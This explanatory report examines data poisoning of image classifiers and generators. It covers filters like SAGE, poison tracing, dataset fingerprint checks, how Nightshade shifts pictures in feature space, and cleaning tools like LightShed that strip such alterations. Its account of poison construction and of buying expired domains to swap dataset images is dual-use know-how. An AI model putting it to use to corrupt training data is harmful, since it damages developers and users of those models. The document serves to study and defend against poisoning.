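How often poisons slip into a base set that people have checked depends on how common they are. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, 1,000 randomly chosen images contain about ten poisons, and annotators who miss 86% of them would leave about nine. If only 0.01% is poisoned, 1,000 random images contain no poisons about 90% of the time. Keeping the base set clean may therefore be easier with web data than with the small benchmarks used to test most filters, unless the attacker knows where the developer will look for verified images.

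SAGE needs confirmed poisons as well as clean images. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Han and colleagues gave it 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisons. Filtering 50,000 images then took four minutes on one graphics processor. But if one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a person would have to examine 20,000 random images to come across two poisons. Someone who missed 86% of the poisons would need to examine about 140,000 images, which would take almost 400 hours. Han and colleagues expect confirmed poisons to come partly from investigations of earlier incidents, which would avoid this search.

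SAGE's results also illustrate that a filter with the same error rates removes more clean images for each poison it catches when poisons are rarer. In one test against gradient matching, it caught 96% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean images, rates similar to those of the filter in the earlier example. Of the 897 images it removed, 480 were poisons, a share of more than half, because the attacker had poisoned 1% of the dataset. With the same rates and 300 poisons among 3 million images, it would remove about 25,000 clean images to catch 288 poisons, and only about 1% of the removed images would be poisoned.

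The choice of verified clean examples also matters. In a separate comparison, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when these examples covered every class equally, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when Han and colleagues chose them at random. Captioned web images are not sorted into a fixed set of classes, so it is unclear how a developer would choose a balanced set.

### Tracing an error back to its cause

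A developer who notices a suspicious error can work backwards from it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji, Zheng and Zhao, 2022) describes a method that starts with the misclassified picture and the model's wrong answer. The method groups the training images by their effect on the model's weights, then uses unlearning to remove one group's influence. If the error is as strong as before, that group probably did not cause it, and the developer can set it aside. Repeating this with smaller groups narrows the search to the images responsible.

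False alarms are less of a problem when the model's error is already known, because tracing looks only for images that contributed to that error. An ordinary filter flags strange images whether or not they do any harm. Any poisoned images that tracing finds could also serve as the confirmed examples that SAGE needs.

Tracing may come too late, for example if a luggage scanner has already let a dangerous bag through. The investigator also needs the picture that triggered the error and a copy of the exact training images, because the original web addresses may no longer return the same files. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that unlearning often fails to remove the effects of poison, which is another concern. But unlearning doesn't have to work as well for tracing as it does for repair, since the investigator only has to see whether the error becomes weaker.

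### Checking files instead of searching them

A developer can also run the fingerprint check that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which ignores what the pictures show and rejects any file that no longer matches the original. This requires no trained model or verified clean examples.

The fingerprint check also discards many harmless files, because a website changes an image's fingerprint whenever it resizes, crops or recompresses the image. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with those that the same links returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The check would therefore reject 62% of the available images, compared with the 1% that the filter in the earlier example wrongly flags.

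COYO-700M uses a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays the same after small changes to an image. Attackers can get around it by designing a poisoned image with the same hash as the original.

Ownership records can narrow the search without discarding so much. To check whether anyone had already carried out their attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains whose images and owner had both changed. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022, but no domain met both conditions. In CC3M, they found only one among the domains that hosted more than ten images, and its new owner was serving advertisements in place of the pictures. Comparing exact fingerprints added two more domains, but their registrations had merely lapsed and their owners were the same. A person could investigate all three domains individually.

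Recording which website supplied each picture also saves work once a developer confirms that one picture is poisoned. The developer can look up the other pictures from that website and remove them all, without having to identify which ones are poisoned.

The checks protect a dataset only if people use them. Carlini and colleagues added an optional fingerprint check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they recorded. But two older collections of face photographs had already published fingerprints, which nearly all the programs for downloading them ignored. Three large datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings had no fingerprints.

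A dataset maintainer could avoid changing links by distributing the images instead of links to them. For LAION-5B this would mean storing several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules often prevent it. A developer who downloads the images once and keeps them at least avoids later swaps.

None of these checks helps against a picture that somebody poisoned before posting it, such as a Nightshade image on an artist's own website. They also don't work for collections that continually gather new web pages, because there is no trusted original version to compare with. For these collections, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the developer would lose clean pictures that appear on only one.

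## Do defences work for image generators?

Vitaly Shmatikov was talking about Nightshade when he said that nobody knew of a robust defence. Artists run their pictures through this tool before posting them online, so that any company training on them without permission will damage its own text-to-image generator. The artist is therefore the poisoner and the company is the defender, although researchers who study these tools often call the poison a "protection" and its removal an "attack".

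Researchers have since published several ways to remove such alterations. Their results weaken Shmatikov's claim for the tools they tested, but provide less evidence about poisons not yet published.

### How Nightshade works

A text-to-image generator learns from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, a widely used one, has two main parts. The first, an autoencoder, compresses each picture into a much smaller representation, which it can decode back into a picture. Training adds random noise to the compressed pictures, and the second part, a network called the denoiser, learns to predict that noise using the captions. To produce a new picture, the generator starts from noise, removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt, and decodes the result.

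The simplest way to poison a generator is to post a picture of a cat with the caption "a picture of a dog". Shawn Shan, Nightshade's lead author, told The Markup that this is fairly easy to undo, because people and many automated systems can tell the caption is wrong.

Nightshade keeps the correct caption and changes the picture instead. To poison the word "dog", it first uses a generator to make a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat. It then looks for a small change to a real dog picture that moves it close to the cat picture in feature space. Using the description by Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, one can write this as

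$$\min_{\delta}\; \|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_{\text{perceptual}}\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is the dog picture, δ is the change to its pixels, *x*<sub>a</sub> is the generated cat picture and *F* maps a picture to its position in feature space. The number ε limits how visible the change can be. The method closely resembles feature collision, the attack that Shafahi and colleagues used on classifiers.

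The altered picture still looks like a dog to people and to standard classifiers, so it matches its caption. But a generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat, and it draws cats when users ask for dogs.

### Why a few hundred pictures can be enough

Generators learn from billions of pictures, but according to the Nightshade paper, usually only thousands relate to any one concept. Suppose a dataset of a billion pictures contains 5,000 of one dog breed. An attacker who adds 100 poisoned pictures of that breed controls only 0.00001% of the dataset but about 2% of the breed's pictures.

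The developers reported that fewer than 100 poisoned samples gave them complete control over what SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, produced for a chosen prompt. MIT Technology Review reported that it took 300 to make Stable Diffusion's dogs look like cats.

The damage also spreads to related words, because the generator represents them similarly. Poisoning "dog" affects "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", and poisoning "fantasy art" affects "dragon" and "a castle in The Lord of the Rings". A company therefore can't protect itself by checking only the pictures whose captions contain the word that produces bad images, since the attacker may have poisoned a related word instead.

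Ben Zhao, who leads the Nightshade team, has estimated that larger models would take thousands of poisoned pictures. That does not necessarily contradict these figures, which are for taking over a single prompt, and a larger dataset is also likely to contain more clean pictures of each concept. But a determined attacker could still poison thousands of pictures, since $1,000 was once enough to buy expired web domains controlling about 204,000 pictures in LAION-400M, though not all of them had suitable captions.

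Poisoned images take time to make. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who uses Nightshade and a related tool called Glaze, said in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* that treating one image can take hours. At two hours each, one computer would need almost three months to treat 1,000 images. Many artists working separately, or an attacker with several computers, could produce that number much faster.

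### Which classifier defences carry over

Many filters built for classifiers, including spectral signatures and Deep k-NN, rely on class labels. Web captions don't sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, so a developer would have to adapt these filters for image generators.

Voting defences are even harder to transfer to image generators. Fifty classifiers can vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among 50 generated pictures. Dividing the data would also leave each generator with few examples of a rare concept, so the 5,000 pictures of a dog breed would become 100 per generator. The proofs for classifiers therefore don't directly guarantee protection against Nightshade.

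Comparing pictures with their captions works for both kinds of model but catches only the crude version of the attack. Shan said his team had also looked at "quite a few kinds of detector mechanisms". Purification, which removes faint patterns from every picture before training, needs neither labels nor votes, so it should be easier to transfer to generators. Later research on generators has focused on detecting the alterations and cleaning the pictures.

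### LightShed

The most direct evidence against Shmatikov's claim comes from *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that detects Nightshade's alterations and removes them. Anyone can download Nightshade, so the researchers could make as many poisoned pictures as they needed. They trained a network on clean and poisoned versions of the same pictures until it could reproduce the difference between the two.

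According to Martin and colleagues, LightShed's network discards what a picture shows and reconstructs only the alteration, as a separate map. LightShed then calculates the map's Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its values are:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the map that has the value *i*. If the map is blank, every point has the same value and the entropy is 0. If half the map has one value and half has another, the entropy is 1. LightShed flags a picture when the entropy exceeds a threshold, and it subtracts the map from the picture to restore something close to the original.

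In the researchers' tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and did not flag any clean ones. If it worked equally well on a real dataset, it would miss one poisoned picture in 5,000, so an attacker who needed 100 to get through would have to place 500,000 altered pictures of the same concept. The false-alarm rate would probably not be zero across the web, but even at 0.01% a company would lose only 500,000 of five billion pictures.

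Foerster and colleagues also tested LightShed on Glaze and other tools. They report that it generalises across different kinds of alteration, so one trained model can recognise pictures altered by several tools, which makes it more useful than a detector that needs a separate model for each. But success against existing tools is limited evidence that LightShed would work against a future one, especially if that tool's designers know how LightShed works. A 2025 University of Cambridge statement describes LightShed's first step as checking for "known poisoning techniques".

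Martin and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, investigated why the alterations are so easy to detect. In every case they examined, the changes Glaze and Nightshade made followed the picture's content and had a regular structure, unlike random noise. The tools alter each picture differently, but the alterations have enough in common for a network to learn to recognise them.

They also found that applying two tools in succession makes the alterations easier to detect. Yet Zhao has recommended that artists use Nightshade first and then Glaze. The combination may give broader protection against a company that doesn't check its data, but it makes it easier for a company that does to find the altered images.

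### Glaze and the imitation of style

Glaze comes from the same University of Chicago team as Nightshade, but its purpose is to stop people from using a generator to copy an artist's style. A forger can train an existing generator further on a few of the artist's pictures, then prompt it for new pictures in that style. Glaze makes small changes to the artist's pictures so that the generator learns a different style, such as cubism instead of a cartoonish one.

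*Glaze* (2023) acknowledged that a forger could still use pictures posted before the tool existed, and that making the protection "future-proof" was an inherent challenge. But it reported that Glaze still worked when somebody tried to smooth the alterations away.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They treated 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, using the tools' strongest settings. To imitate a forger, they then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the treated pictures and generated new ones from ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse".

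The researchers compared ordinary training with four methods meant to overcome the protection. Three use existing software to clean the pictures before training. The fourth is more complicated and requires access to the generator's internal workings.

Automatic measures are unreliable for judging style, so Hönig and colleagues asked people recruited online to compare pairs of pictures, one from a generator trained on treated art and the other from a generator trained on the originals. Five people judged each pair for style and for quality. They would choose the picture from the generator trained on treated art about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

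With the best single cleaning method, the median artist's result was above 40% for each of the three tools, so most of the protection was gone, though a small effect remained on average. Glaze's developers had objected that an earlier cleaning method had limited effect for artists whose work the generator had not already learned well. This method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), which answers that objection.

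Glaze often failed even when the forger did not try to remove the alterations. With ordinary training, people preferred the picture based on treated art to one based on untreated art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original tests implied a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the training program and its settings. This fragility may reassure those defending a model against poisoning, since artists can't control which program a forger uses.

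For most artists, trying all four methods and choosing the best result for each prompt worked at least as well as training on the original pictures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the forger got four attempts with the treated pictures and only one with the originals. But a real forger could also try several methods and keep the best picture.

The study has other limits. The judges were not professional artists, partly because most artists the researchers approached did not want to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. Hönig and colleagues argue that the opinions of ordinary people, who are potential buyers, still matter. Ten artists are also too few to explain why the results varied so much between them. The protection appeared strongest for artists whose style the generator could not imitate well even from untreated pictures.

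The study did not test Nightshade, and a forger has an easier task than a company that trains a generator on web data. The forger has a small collection and may know that the artist treated every picture. A company has to find the altered pictures among billions or clean the whole dataset, which would take more computing time and might change the unaltered ones. The results for Glaze are therefore indirect evidence about Nightshade, but they show that simple cleaning can defeat a popular form of image alteration.

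### Poisons that nobody has seen

LightShed has to be trained on examples of poisoned pictures. If an attacker never released their tool, the defender would have no examples until somebody found some of the pictures it had poisoned. Keeping only the code secret would not stop a defender from making examples if the program itself is public. Glaze's developers did not share its code, but Hönig and colleagues could still run the released application on pictures of their choice.

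General cleaning methods avoid this problem because they rely on knowledge of ordinary pictures rather than examples of the poison. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that readily available generators that turn one picture into another can now defeat protections based on small alterations. It predicts that the threat will grow as these generators improve, and argues for protections that can withstand it. The same improvements should help companies defend themselves against poisoning.

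However, a cleaning method that works on existing alterations may fail against one designed to survive it. After Hönig and colleagues told the developers of the affected tools about their results, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which targets the methods in the study, as version 2.0 had not stopped them. A poisoner can therefore respond to a published defence, although an update aimed at four known methods is little evidence that the tool will withstand a new one.

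Poisoners also have to keep the picture recognisable, which makes defences harder to evade. Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* reports that alterations would have to be much more random to block tools like LightShed, and that this could make the picture unrecognisable to people. Foerster told the magazine that her team had considered how to build a much stronger alteration, but could not guarantee that nobody would break it in another way. Martin and colleagues also suggest research into less regular alterations. Until somebody builds and tests one, it is unclear how much it would visibly damage the picture.

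Hönig and colleagues think artists will remain at a disadvantage whatever tool comes next. An artist has to alter a picture before posting it and cannot change copies already downloaded, so a forger can wait for a better cleaning method and try again. Gautam Kamath, quoted in Scientific American, similarly says that "these are not future-proof tools."

The argument is strongest for a forger who has plenty of time. A company that trains on newly collected pictures has to choose its defences before training begins. If a new poison gets through, a cleaning tool published a year later will help only with the next model, because the current one has already learned from the poisoned pictures. The company can go back to an older version, as Smithsonian Magazine notes, but it may have to repeat an expensive training run. A new poison could therefore work for a while even if defenders always found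 a way to remove it eventually.

Researchers' tests show that image generators can be defended against some data poisoning. The tests don't establish that a generator would withstand a poisoner who knows about LightShed or a general cleaning method and has time to design around it.

### Is filtering a defeat for the artist?

A company can delete the pictures LightShed flags, or restore them and train on them. Shan was talking about deletion when he said that "we also win" if companies filter the pictures out. Foerster and colleagues are more worried about restoration, which would let a company use the pictures despite the artist's objection.

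Who benefits depends on what each person or company wants:

| Who | If the company deletes the altered pictures | If the company restores them |
|---|---|---|
| A company that wants a generator without planted errors | Gets what it wants | Gets what it wants |
| A company that wants a particular artist's work | Loses the pictures | Gets what it wants |
| An artist who wants to stay out of the training data | Gets what they want | Loses |
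| Artists who want companies to pay for pictures | May gain some bargaining power | Gain little if restoration is cheap |
| An attacker who wants the generator to make errors | Fails | Fails |

Shan is therefore right that an artist may benefit from filtering. But deleting images still counts as a successful defence against poisoning if the model learns nothing harmful and loses few useful pictures, so both the artist and the company can get what they want.

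The loss might become serious if many artists used the tools. A company that deleted every altered picture could be left with little recent digital art, and its generator would probably be worse at producing it. Zhao hopes this outcome will encourage companies to pay for pictures, since Nightshade could make unlicensed data slower and more expensive to use. Accurate detection reduces that expense, and cheap restoration would remove most of the incentive to pay.

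Critics worry that the tools give artists a false sense of security. Hönig and colleagues warn that an artist who trusts a weak protection may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The tools also slightly damage the pictures. Zakuga told Scientific American that she could sometimes notice the changes in her own work but considered them a "necessary sacrifice". She called the tools "the best solution we have now".

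Supporters reply that artists have few other ways to influence large companies. Shan acknowledged that there might be "some collateral damage" but thought it was worth accepting to give artists some power. Zhao admitted that people could use the technique maliciously, and Nightshade's developers described commercial uses, such as making a generator draw Teslas whenever somebody asks for "luxury cars". A good filter would stop this misuse, because an advertiser would gain nothing from having its pictures filtered out, but it would still give artists part of what they want.

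### Effects on commercial generators

Nobody appears to have published a measured case of Nightshade damaging a commercial image generator. The successful experiments used models that the researchers trained themselves.

Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page. But that figure does not show how many pictures people altered, whether companies collected those pictures, or whether the pictures passed the companies' filters. Many of the downloads may also have been of Glaze, which is not designed to corrupt what a model learns about words such as "dog".

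Companies have said little about how they handle poisoned images. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked in 2023 how they might react to Nightshade. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says AI companies filter and review their data, which makes commercial systems considerably harder to poison, but gives no measurements.

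The lack of a known case could mean that the poisons are too rare, that the companies' filters catch them, or that the companies discover the damage before releasing a model. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they usually don't know which pictures a commercial generator learned from. Even if a generator repeatedly drew the wrong animal, they could not easily trace the mistake to Nightshade. A company could trace it by training one model with the suspected pictures and an otherwise identical one without them, but it would have to pay for a second training run and would have little reason to publish the result.
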